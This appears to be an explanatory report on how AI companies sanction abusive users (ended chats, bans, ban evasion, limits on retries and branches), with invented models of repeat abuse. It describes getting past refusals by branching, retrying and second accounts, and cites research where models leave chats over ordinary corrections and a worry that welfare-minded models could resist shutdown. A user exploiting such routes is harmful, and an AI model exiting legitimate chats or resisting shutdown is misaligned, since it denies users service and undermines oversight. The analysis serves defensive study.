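# Do ended conversations and account bans reduce repeated abuse of AI assistants?

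## The sanctions, the users and a way to measure success

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that converse in ordinary language and carry out tasks on request. A minority of users abuse them by insulting or tormenting the assistant, asking it for help with violence or the sexual exploitation of children, or using it to run frauds. The companies respond with sanctions at two levels. An interaction-level sanction, mainly ending the chat, affects one conversation and leaves the account open. An account-level sanction affects everything a user does through one account and ranges from a warning to a permanent ban.

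A user whose chat has ended can open another one, and a banned user can try to return through a different account, which is known as ban evasion. How much abuse the sanctions remove therefore depends on how often people come back, how quickly the company catches them again, and what the people who stay away do instead.

### From refusal to police referral

The mildest response is a refusal, after which the conversation stays open and the user can rephrase the request. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, having an answer blocked does not by itself count as a violation, and people with legitimate work in fields such as computer security can apply for adjusted filters.

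Ending the conversation goes a step further. Anthropic gave Claude this ability as a last resort after several attempts at redirection have failed, and the user can start a new chat immediately. OpenAI announced something similar for ChatGPT on October 30, 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that several such endings may lead OpenAI to pause the account. Counting endings toward a suspension makes each one more serious for the user, who would otherwise lose only a few seconds.

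A warning is the mildest account-level sanction, but it can come with harsher ones. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the user to help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Further violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

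Anthropic also reserves the right to throttle or limit an account, which leaves the user with a slower or smaller service. *Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021), a law-review survey of about three dozen sanctions that internet services have imposed, describes an earlier limit of this kind in the online game League of Legends, which puts some players in a low-priority queue so that they wait longer for each match. A suspension locks the user out temporarily, while a ban is permanent. Goldman notes that a suspension with no end date works just like a ban.

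OpenAI's process for banning users starts with automated detection tools, including classifiers (programs trained to sort content into categories such as permitted and forbidden) and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained reviewers then look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

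Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new account, an existing account or someone else's, and forbids other people from giving them access. Both companies therefore aim to ban people, but their enforcement tools act on accounts, which causes much of the difficulty with bans.

Referral to the police is the most severe step and the only one that can reach a user offline. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI cited. The company passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities then arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son.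 He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies his guilt.

Child-safety reports are far more numerous. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs.

### The users and what they do

People who break the rules differ in how easily they stop. An impulsive user lashes out at the assistant after a bad answer, or types something forbidden to see what happens, and one ended chat or warning may be enough to stop them. A persistent user will open a new chat, perhaps even a new free account, but gives up once returning becomes difficult. A determined user keeps returning after sanctions and will spend effort or money to do so.

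A company can tell these users apart only by applying a sanction and watching what they do next. The sanction also affects which categories it can distinguish. For example, persistent and determined users look the same if they only have to click a button to start a new chat.

The abuse varies as much as the people who commit it. Anthropic prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", although it says it is highly uncertain whether those models have any moral status. If cruelty does harm a model, the harm happens during the conversation, so ending the conversation early directly reduces it.

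The damage from requests for harmful help, by contrast, happens outside the chat, when somebody acts on an answer. A single useful reply may do a great deal of damage, while an hour of refused requests may do none, so it matters whether the user is sanctioned before getting a useful reply.

Organised misuse comes from groups, or from individuals running something like a business. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers accounts that OpenAI banned over romance scams, the impersonation of law firms and US officials, and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes how the company banned a whole cluster of accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Organised misuse also includes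 distillation, which is copying a model's outputs in bulk to train another model, and the unauthorised resale of access.

Groups like these treat the loss of an account as a business expense, so they are determined users almost by definition. Cruelty toward the model probably comes more from impulsive and persistent users, though this is a guess based on the motives involved. Requests for harmful help could come from anyone, from a curious teenager to a person planning an attack.

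### What changes when the chat is private

Most research on bans concerns social platforms, where people post for an audience. Goldman sorts his three dozen sanctions into actions against a piece of content, actions against an account, reductions in visibility, financial penalties and a miscellaneous group. Many of them need an audience. Yelp, the review site, puts warning badges on the pages of businesses it believes have manipulated their reviews. Twitter took away the blue check, its mark of a verified identity, for severe or repeated violations. YouTube has moved videos it suspected of spam promotion to new addresses, which wipes out their view counts and comments. Nobody else reads a private chat with an assistant, so the company can't damage the user's reputation or reduce their reach.

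A person banned from an AI assistant also loses less than someone banned from a social platform. A replacement account on a social platform starts without followers, and rebuilding a following may take years. A replacement account with an assistant gives access to the same model from the first message. The person may lose old conversations and saved settings, which will hurt someone who has built their working life around the assistant, but someone who only wants answers may hardly notice.

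Punishing one user also teaches other users little. OpenAI notes that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user, so other people never see it. However, the company doesn't have to wait for a bystander to complain, because its own model takes part in every exchange.

Users can also switch easily to a rival assistant or, if they have suitable hardware, run an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's files, so its developer cannot ban a user from it. A harasser on a social network often wants a particular audience and has to return to wherever that audience is, whereas someone who wants a phishing email can get it from any model that will write one.

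Easy alternatives give a banned user less reason to return to the original service, but they also make displacement more likely, meaning that the abuse moves to another service or model after a sanction. We can't tell by reasoning alone whether a return rate measured on Reddit or Twitter is too high or too low for an assistant. It could be too high because an assistant lacks the audience that draws people back, or too low because a new assistant account is as useful as the old one.

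### A simple model of repeated abuse

Suppose a user would abuse a service for a total time L if nobody intervened. Each episode lasts a time T, the time to sanction, before the company steps in. After each sanction, the user returns with probability r, the return rate, and otherwise stops for good.

The first episode always happens. The second happens with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on, until the episodes have filled the time L. That takes n = L/T of them. Adding up the episodes, each weighted by its probability, gives the expected amount of abuse:

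A = T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

The sanctions remove the fraction 1 − A/L of the abuse on the service. If a share s of the removed abuse moves elsewhere and does equal harm there, the net reduction is:

(1 − A/L)(1 − s)

A user who always returns has r = 1. In that case A approaches L, and the sanctions achieve nothing, however many the company imposes.

All the numbers below are invented. They show how the formula behaves and do not estimate what happens on any real service.

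| Invented case | L | T | r | Expected abuse A | Cut in abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, user who often gives up | 365 days | 10 days | 0.6 | 25 days | 93% |
| Bans, determined user | 365 days | 10 days | 0.95 | about 169 days | 54% |
| Ended conversations | 10 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.98 | about 8.3 hours | 17% |

At a return rate of 0.6, the user comes back after most bans, but abuse still falls by 93% because only about 8% of such users would return after five bans in a row. At a return rate of 0.95, 77% would return after five bans, and the determined user still commits almost half of the abuse they would have committed that year without bans.

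A company can improve on that in two ways. Catching the determined user after five days instead of ten cuts expected abuse from 169 days to about 98. Keeping the ten days but lowering the return rate from 0.95 to 0.90 also cuts it to about 98. When rⁿ is small, A is close to T/(1 − r), so halving the time to sanction has about the same effect as doubling the chance that the user quits. In theory, a company could therefore get the same reduction from better detection or from making it harder to return.

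Real populations include users with different return rates. If 90 users have a return rate of 0.6, 10 determined users have a return rate of 0.95, and all face bans after ten days, abuse across the group falls by about 89%, but the determined users' share of the remaining abuse rises from 10% to about 43%. If 30% of the removed abuse then reappeared on other services and did the same harm there, the net reduction would be about 62%. The evidence on how much abuse actually moves comes mostly from other kinds of platform.

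Ended conversations do badly in the table because users can easily start a new chat, which is why the invented return rate is as high as 0.98. Ending each chat after six minutes instead of thirty would raise the cut from 17% to about 57% if the return rate stayed the same. But a company that wants its model to try redirection first, as Anthropic does, accepts a longer T in order to end fewer conversations that could have recovered.

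Among other simplifications, the model holds r constant, though each new ban might wear down a user's patience or teach the user how to avoid the next one. Even if no individual changes, the return rate among the remaining users will rise, because the people who give up easily tend to leave first. In the mixed group above, about 64% return after the first ban. After five bans, roughly seven of the 90 and nearly eight of the 10 remain, and about 78% of them will return after the next ban. A company could wrongly conclude from these figures that its bans were making people more stubborn.

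Another assumption of the model is that users come back immediately. If the determined user instead takes ten days to return after each ban, fewer episodes fit into the year, and expected abuse falls from 169 days to about 122. A suspension imposes the same kind of delay, so it removes some abuse even when everybody returns. The gain can be small, though, since a user who sits out a 24-hour pause and then goes undetected for ten days loses only one day in eleven, or 9%.

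### Fewer accounts, fewer abusers, less harm

Companies can easily count the accounts they close, but that count is a poor measure of success because it can be higher when bans reduce abuse less. In the model, 100 users with a return rate of 0.6 would receive about 250 bans in total over a year, and abuse would fall by 93%. With a return rate of 0.95, they would receive roughly 1,700 bans, and abuse would fall by 54%.

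Counting abusers is a better measure, although it can also make a company's results look better than they are. In the mixed group, only one or two of the original 100 users would still be abusing the service at the end of the year. The number of abusers would fall by about 98%, but the amount of abuse would fall by 89%, because the determined users would commit so much of it before they stopped.

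Harm has to be measured separately, because a day of one person's abuse can be far worse than a day of another's. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each day of abuse by a determined user does ten times the harm of a day by anyone else. The same bans in the same mixed group would then cut harm by about 72%, and the 10 determined users would cause about 88% of the remaining harm. If the few who stay are running frauds or planning violence, a service could drive out nearly all its abusers and still have most of its serious problem.

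A case in Canada shows that banning an account may not shut out the person behind it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company did not alert the police at the time because it had found no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the person had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who try to return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary did not say what the person had used it for. A count of closed accounts would include the June ban but would not show that the person had another account.

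Totals also include mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans on appeal. A wrongful sanction, one against a user who broke no rule, adds to the number of closed accounts without removing any abuse. The formula for A has no term for wrongful sanctions, and a company could shorten T by banning people on weaker evidence.

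OpenAI may publish better figures, but it is hard to be confident that it will. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how effective its safeguards are. As Rijo points out, the company has not committed to publishing how many accounts it bans or how many chats end automatically, and it gave its figure of 200 police referrals without one from an earlier quarter for comparison. Counts of bans and ended chats would not be enough to estimate r or T. A company would also have to identify which new accounts belong to people it has already sanctioned, and any returning users it missed would make its bans look more effective than they were.

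## Ending the conversation

Apart from a refusal, ending the chat is the mildest sanction, since the user can open a new chat with one click. It should also be the easiest to study, because the user normally stays logged in to the same account and the company can see what they do next. The best-documented example is Claude's ability to end chats. Anthropic built it mainly to protect Claude, in case the model has interests that abuse could harm, and did little to stop the user from starting again.

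### What happens in the chat

Claude Opus 4 could end chats by July 2025, and Anthropic announced the feature that August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The feature is a tool, a command the model can issue during a conversation, like a web search. Anthropic intended it for extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, and expected the vast majority of people never to notice it.

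Before ending an abusive conversation, Claude has to refuse and try several times to redirect the user. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that the instructions for the conversation-ending tool also required Claude to give an explicit warning, so an abusive user gets one more chance to change course. A user can also ask Claude to end the chat, in which case Claude explains that the step is permanent and asks for confirmation.

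Anthropic made an exception for people who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Claude should keep talking to them however abusive they become, presumably because ending the conversation could leave them alone in a crisis. OpenAI's announced feature for ChatGPT seems to do the opposite for some of the same people, since it ends chats when a user appears fixated on violence. If someone described plans to hurt a relative, Claude might continue the conversation while ChatGPT ended it. Neither company appears to have published evidence on which approach is safer.

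Once Claude ends a chat, the user can't send any more messages in it. Their other conversations are unaffected, and the notice that the chat has ended includes buttons for starting a new one and giving feedback. The user can also edit or retry an earlier message, which creates a branch of the ended conversation. Anthropic allowed this so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them, but it also lets an abusive user return to the same exchange.

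The tool can take a lot of provocation to trigger. When a reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the model kept chatting. One attempt is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's description of the tool as a last resort.

### Which products have it

At launch, the feature existed only in Anthropic's consumer chat products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) describes it as a response to abuse on both Claude.ai, the main chat service, and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so it has since reached at least one more product. It is less clear which models have it, since Anthropic's launch post still names only Opus 4 and 4.1, and the coverage of the 2026 rule lists no later ones.

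The feature does not appear to extend to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. API developers' software usually stores the conversation and resends it to the model with each new message, so Anthropic has no chat window to lock.

Developers can build their own version, and at least one has built a harsher one. Ensign and colleagues describe Auren, a subscription service for personal growth that runs on Claude. Its model can block a user from all chats, not just the current one, for a period it sets. Repeated or very serious offences bring longer blocks, which can be permanent.

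### The rule against cruelty

For its first year, the feature had no matching rule about how people should treat Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced a prohibition on sustained cruelty to the company's models, which took effect on November 12. The prohibition is in a section of the policy that also covers bullying, the promotion of suicide and the glorification of animal cruelty.

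Anthropic wants to apply the rule only in extreme cases. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the rule targets repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing models for research. A programmer who swears at Claude over broken code would not break the rule. Harder cases will depend on the user's purpose, which somebody has to infer from the text of the chat. A long scene in which a character torments a machine could be a draft of a novel or a pretext for cruelty, and the text may be identical in either case.

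EconoTimes reports that ending the conversation remains Anthropic's primary response to abusive behaviour. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, cites a reply on X to the same effect and notes that the new wording does not mention banning users.

Anthropic's policy does not rule out bans for cruelty to Claude. Its one general sentence on enforcement lets the company warn users, or limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects them of breaking any of the rules. Read literally, that covers cruelty to Claude. The policy does not set a number of ended chats that would lead to a suspension, whereas OpenAI has indicated that it may pause an account after several. It would be odd for Anthropic to ignore the number, since a run of ended chats is strong evidence that the cruelty was sustained.

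The rule also applies to people who use Claude through the API or another company's product, where Claude may be unable to end the chat. Anthropic may have only account-level sanctions to use against those users.

Opening a new chat after Claude ends one does not itself break Anthropic's policy. The policy forbids users from intentionally bypassing restrictions in Anthropic's products, but the company's notice that the chat has ended includes a button to start a new one. A user breaks the policy again only if they resume the cruelty.

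### Sparing the model

Locking the chat immediately spares Claude the rest of an abusive conversation, whether or not the user learns anything. Because the feature inconveniences very few people, Anthropic sees it as a precaution with little downside in case its models have moral status.

Goa reports that Kyle Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, put the probability that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own probability of being conscious at 15% to 20% in tests that Anthropic published. The model's estimate is weak evidence, because a language model's statements about itself reflect the text and training that produced it.

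Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested how the model behaved when it could end conversations with simulated users. The tests were part of a welfare assessment in the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and risks. In its launch post for the conversation-ending feature, the company reported that Claude tended to end harmful conversations. It also reported that Claude had a strong preference against harmful tasks and showed a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors. These reactions appeared mainly when users persisted after Claude had refused and tried to redirect them, which is the situation the feature now covers. The post gives no rates, and apparent distress in a model's text does not establish that the model feels anything.

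Ensign and two colleagues, including Fish, provide numbers, though for other models. They took real conversations between people and OpenAI's models from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and replayed them to three open-weight models. The model could leave the conversation at each user message. In one version it left by calling a tool, in another by writing a set phrase, and in a third the researchers interrupted the chat to ask whether it wanted to leave.

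The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method, but those figures are too high for two reasons. When the researchers checked one model's answers to the direct question, about 22% of its exits were mistakes. Often the user had been asking for translations or rewrites, and the model treated the researchers' question as more text to translate or rewrite. The models also left more readily when they were reading another model's replies instead of their own, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimated that models would leave 0.06% to 7% of real conversations. Claude's rate should be near the bottom of that range or below it, because these models could leave at any time and Claude has to exhaust its alternatives first.

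The models left in response to harmful requests and abusive users, as the researchers expected, but also when a user correctly pointed out a mistake, wrote in capital letters or raised a disgusting subject. After one correction, Qwen2.5-7B's stated reason for leaving was that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. If a company let its assistant leave this freely, many of the chats it ended would be with users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's last-resort rule guards against that, although Ensign and colleagues suspect that the rule also keeps the model in some conversations it has good reason to leave.

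They then wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 test prompts, and ran it on a much wider range of models. The median OpenAI model left the conversation in 1.7% of cases, the median Anthropic model in 2.2% and the median open-weight model in 3.9%. The results show that many models will leave some conversations, but each test is a single message, so BailBench doesn't show how models respond to the sustained abuse that the October rule prohibits.

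Another problem is that which prompts a model left depended heavily on how the exit was offered. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question. That is fair, but a company that wants to respect a model's preferences needs to know which of the conflicting choices to follow.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, denies that AI systems are conscious and opposes protecting model welfare, which he calls "very dangerous" in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He argues that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. This could happen if a model that gives weight to its own interests started to weigh them against an instruction to shut down.

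Suleyman's objection is a limited argument against ending chats, because a company can lock a chat without teaching its model anything about the model's own welfare. Microsoft's own Bing Chat was ending conversations in 2023 for reasons unrelated to welfare. An automated classifier could end a chat, and according to purported copies of the assistant's instructions, it was supposed to stop responding when a conversation became confrontational. Users complained that it cut them off too often. Suleyman's objection applies more directly to Anthropic's reasons for the feature, especially if those reasons become part of training. Ensign and colleagues speculate, on the other side, that models may be more likely to misbehave when they are stuck in situations that conflict with their preferences. Both claims are predictions with little evidence so far.

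Someone who accepts the welfare argument can still doubt how much this feature protects Claude. Before ending a conversation, Claude has already received abuse, tried several times to redirect the user and given a warning. If the user opens another chat, Claude normally can't see the previous conversation and may go through the same sequence again. If each conversation counts separately, ending one shortens that exchange but doesn't prevent further abuse in a new chat.

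### Changing the user's behaviour

The argument that ending a chat will improve behaviour depends mostly on how impulsive users respond. Ending the chat interrupts them during an outburst and makes clear that their behaviour was unacceptable. For someone who was only venting, even a pause of a few seconds might help.

Ending a chat might also limit harm from users who want dangerous information. Ensign and colleagues tested jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, on two open-weight models. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with a request but still chose to leave the conversation in an estimated 0% to 2% of cases. With some jailbreaks, this rose to as much as 34%. A model that has been tricked into answering may therefore still end the conversation, which would at least stop follow-up questions.

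A user loses almost nothing when an assistant ends a conversation, and someone who torments it for fun could easily treat the ending as a win. Ensign and colleagues list another risk, that users will learn to avoid triggering the ending without becoming less abusive. Someone who knows that Claude gives a warning can back off when warned and resume a few messages later.

No published experiment tests whether ending a chat improves behaviour. The closest evidence is older and concerns what a chatbot says while the conversation is still open. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) had crowd workers rate how appropriately various systems responded to verbal abuse. Polite refusals consistently scored well, but the ratings don't show whether these replies stopped the abuse.

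Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) measured that directly in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. They worked on Stanford's chatbot for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which Alexa owners talked to bots built by university teams. Between May and August 2020, they collected 13,276 conversations in which a user said something offensive. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, possibly because Alexa has a female voice by default.

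When the bot detected an offensive remark, it adopted one of eight styles of reply and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. Four styles used a redirect, in which the bot immediately proposed a new subject, such as the user's favourite musician. Some also used the user's name, if they had given one. The researchers then checked whether the user said anything else offensive in the same conversation.

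| Bot's reply | Conversations | Offended again | Average turns until next offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely avoids the topic | 1,724 | 92% | 1.0 |
| Avoids it and uses the user's name | 867 | 94% | 1.0 |
| Asks why the user said that | 1,755 | 95% | 1.1 |
| Asks why and uses the name | 836 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Avoids it and redirects | 1,759 | 47% | 7.3 |
| Avoids it, uses the name and redirects | 860 | 41% | 8.6 |
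| Objects to the remark and redirects | 1,859 | 47% | 6.8 |
| Sympathises and redirects | 1,814 | 43% | 6.7 |

Redirecting the user to a new subject roughly halved the rate of repeat offences, and hardly anything else made a difference. Telling the user that the remark was inappropriate worked no better than ignoring it, as long as a new subject followed. Asking for a reason did slightly worse than avoidance, because people mostly answered by repeating themselves. A polite brush-off, similar to what crowd workers had liked in 2019, failed 92% of the time.

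Using the person's name helped a little, but only when the bot also offered a new subject. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), an earlier report on the same chatbot, found that using a name made avoidance more effective and asking why less effective. The larger experiment found neither effect when the bot did not offer a new subject.

After a reply without a redirect, nearly all the users offended again in their next turn, and the few who didn't typically left after about one more turn. With a redirect, those who stopped offending talked for another 12 to 16 turns on average. The new subject seems to have worked by giving people something else to do. Ending a chat gives them nothing to do except start another, so there is little reason to expect it to calm anyone in the same way.

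The figures support Anthropic's decision to make Claude try redirection first. If every redirect worked as well as the sympathetic one in the Stanford experiment, only about 8% of offensive users would still be offending after three redirects. The true share would probably be higher, since a person who ignores one change of subject is more likely to ignore the next. Even so, most impulsive users should have stopped before Claude considers ending the chat. The people whose chats it ends have already ignored several redirections and a warning, so they will be harder to influence than the average rude user. A high return rate among them would not be surprising.

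The experiment is limited evidence on ending conversations, because the bot never ended one and Li and colleagues counted repeat offences only within a single conversation. Following users across conversations would have been hard, since Alexa assigned each new conversation to a randomly chosen team's bot, and a returning user might well have met a different one. The bot was also a scripted voice bot from 2020, far less capable of holding someone's interest than a current assistant. Li and colleagues detected repeat offences with a list of phrases, and about one in six of the remarks it flagged were false alarms. This may make redirects look less effective than they were, because the redirected conversations ran longer and left more chances for false alarms.

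*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a review of safety problems in chatbots, cautioned that success on measures such as re-offence rates may not be enough. Li and colleagues warned that if a bot with a female voice responds to sexual remarks by changing the subject, people may learn that such remarks go unnoticed. Ending the chat has an advantage over changing the subject, because users are less likely to mistake it for approval.

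### What users do after an ended chat

No company appears to have published data on what users do after an assistant ends their chat, or even on how many chats are ended. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans (1.45 million in the second half of 2025), but Goa found in October 2026 that the company had released no figures on how often Claude ends chats.

A single user may account for many ended conversations. Among the WildChat conversations that models chose to leave in a study by Ensign and colleagues, 728 were about fish dying from flatulence, and the researchers think one user probably wrote all of them. These conversations were more strange than abusive, but if an assistant had ended each one, a company could have reported 728 successful interventions even though the user's behavior hadn't changed.

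A useful figure would be the share of ended chats after which the same account resumes the abuse within, say, a week. Anthropic could calculate it without identifying who is behind a new account, which is the hard part of measuring ban evasion. It would not count people who switched accounts or moved to another service, but few users have a reason to do either when they can start a new chat immediately.

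The company would need to count abuse with a separate classifier. If it counted only further ended chats, it would miss abuse by users who had learned to stop at the warning. It would also need a comparison group, because some people would have calmed down anyway. It could, for example, make a random half of users wait briefly after the lock before opening a new chat. That would test the effect of a delay without exposing Claude to more abuse. OpenAI will have to keep some of these records anyway if it wants to count ended chats toward a pause on the account.

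## Limits on retries, branches and new chats

After Claude ends a chat, the user can continue within seconds in a new chat or a branch of the old one.

### What a branch removes

A language model normally has access to a conversation only through the text it reads before each reply. If a user edits the fifth message of a twenty-message chat, the model reads only the first four messages and the new fifth. Suppose Claude had refused a request in message six, tried to change the subject in message eight and given a warning in message ten. None of that appears in the new branch, so Claude would have to start the sequence again, as it would in a new chat.

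Other assistants work in much the same way. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) reports that branching a ChatGPT conversation creates a separate chat with the history up to the chosen message and leaves the original intact. Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), a guide drafted by Claude, reports that as of May 2026, editing a Gemini message permanently replaced the old exchange, while Claude and ChatGPT saved both versions. In each case, the model answers from the shorter history.

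A branch can be more useful to an abusive user than a new chat, which discards the whole conversation. The branch can drop only the refusals and keep the rest, including any long story or project the user had built up.

### The cost of closing branches

Ordinary users like branches for the same reason, so Anthropic allows them even after the model ends a chat. Without branches, a model that ended a chat by mistake could destroy an innocent user's work.

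In 2026, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT users to editing only their latest message. In *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a thread on the company's forum, users threatened to cancel their subscriptions or move to Claude. One built fictional worlds by changing a detail and continuing from that point, and now had a chat list full of separate branches. Others had used edits to explore side questions without cluttering the main conversation. The users understood that the change was meant to load conversations faster, and it apparently had nothing to do with abuse. Their examples are ordinary uses that a general limit on branches would disrupt, although people who post complaints are not a fair sample of ChatGPT's users.

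A company could instead block branching only in chats that ended because of abuse, perhaps leaving the old text available to read and copy. Or it could allow branching, so that users keep their work, but add the reason the earlier version ended to the model's context.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether limiting branches reduces abuse of an AI assistant. OpenAI may be able to run one. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?*, the company was testing different versions of editing and branching on subgroups of users. If OpenAI assigned those subgroups at random, it could compare how often users in each one resumed a request that ChatGPT had refused.

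### Why the number of attempts matters

A model that refuses nearly every time can still fail against someone who keeps asking, because one useful answer to a dangerous request may be enough to cause harm.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

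1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), ten attempts give the user about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred attempts give 63%, and 300 give 95%.

When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, cutting the number of attempts by some factor lowers the user's overall chance of success about as much as cutting the success rate per attempt by the same factor. Thirty attempts at 1% give the user about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, and so do 300 attempts at 0.1%. A company that can't make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed could get a similar benefit by allowing a tenth as many attempts.

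Real attempts are not independent, partly because a model may refuse one request every time and occasionally answer another. If half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average chance of success is still 1% for a single attempt, but it levels off near 50% after many attempts. Users also learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success on later attempts. The table compares these cases, again with invented probabilities.

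| Attempts | Independent, 1% each | Half the requests can never succeed | User improves from 1% to 2% after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 85% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | over 99% |

Attempts within the same conversation also affect each other. Earlier refusals may make the model more likely to refuse the next request, or a long argument may make it less likely to refuse. A branch removes both influences, so repeated attempts from the same point are closer to independent. The company can also change the odds if it notices the pattern and intervenes. Researchers testing repeated attempts on real models have generally found that the chance of getting a harmful answer rises with the number of tries.

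### Limiting the conversation or the account

A limit on each conversation does little to reduce the total number of attempts. If an assistant locked each chat after ten attempts, a user could still make 300 attempts by using 30 chats. If each new chat took ten seconds to open, opening the other 29 would take less than five minutes.

In February 2023, Microsoft limited chats with its Bing chatbot to control the model rather than its users. The chatbot had sometimes gone off topic or given rude answers. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft blamed very long sessions for confusing the model and capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text.

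Clearing the text suited Microsoft's purpose because the long history was causing the problem. It might also stop a user from gradually steering a model toward a harmful answer over dozens of messages. But it would not stop someone who repeatedly makes the same request, who benefits from a clean start.

The daily cap would hinder repeated requests more. If each turn were an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, a user with 50 turns a day would have a 39% chance of at least one success each day and would need six days to make 300 attempts.

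After a backlash on social media, Microsoft raised both caps within days, to six turns per session and 60 per day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported. It did so even though its data showed that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. By June 1 the caps had reached 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), which would have let someone make all 300 attempts in one day. Microsoft's announcements gave no figures on abuse, so the episode is better evidence of the limits' unpopularity than of their effect on abuse.

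An account limit can spare most ordinary users if it counts only violations. Under OpenAI's plan to consider pausing an account after several ended chats, for example, a person can have hundreds of harmless conversations without getting closer to a pause. But such a limit doesn't count attempts that the violation detector misses, and the detector's false alarms could lead to a wrongful sanction.

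OpenAI can also block individual users of apps that other companies build on its models. To make this possible, the developer gives each user a safety identifier, a code that lets OpenAI tell users apart. In its developer documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI describes blocking an identifier completely after detecting a violation with high confidence. The block applies to every new chat the user starts in that app, but OpenAI warns that it works only if the developer stops blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which makes a mistake hard to correct.

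A second account weakens any limit on the first unless the company links the two. Many people have two accounts for innocent reasons, such as separating work from private life. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's mobile apps have let users stay signed in to both. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, each account keeps its own chats and memory. Companies could make extra accounts harder to get by limiting the number per device or payment card.

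### Remembering violations across chats

A count of violations can trigger a pause but doesn't show what the user was trying to do, which a record kept across chats could. If someone asks in one chat how to hurt a relative and in another when that relative usually walks home, the second question looks harmless by itself, but a model with the record could refuse it immediately. The model could also recognise a request it had already refused ten times and skip some of the redirection it would offer a new user.

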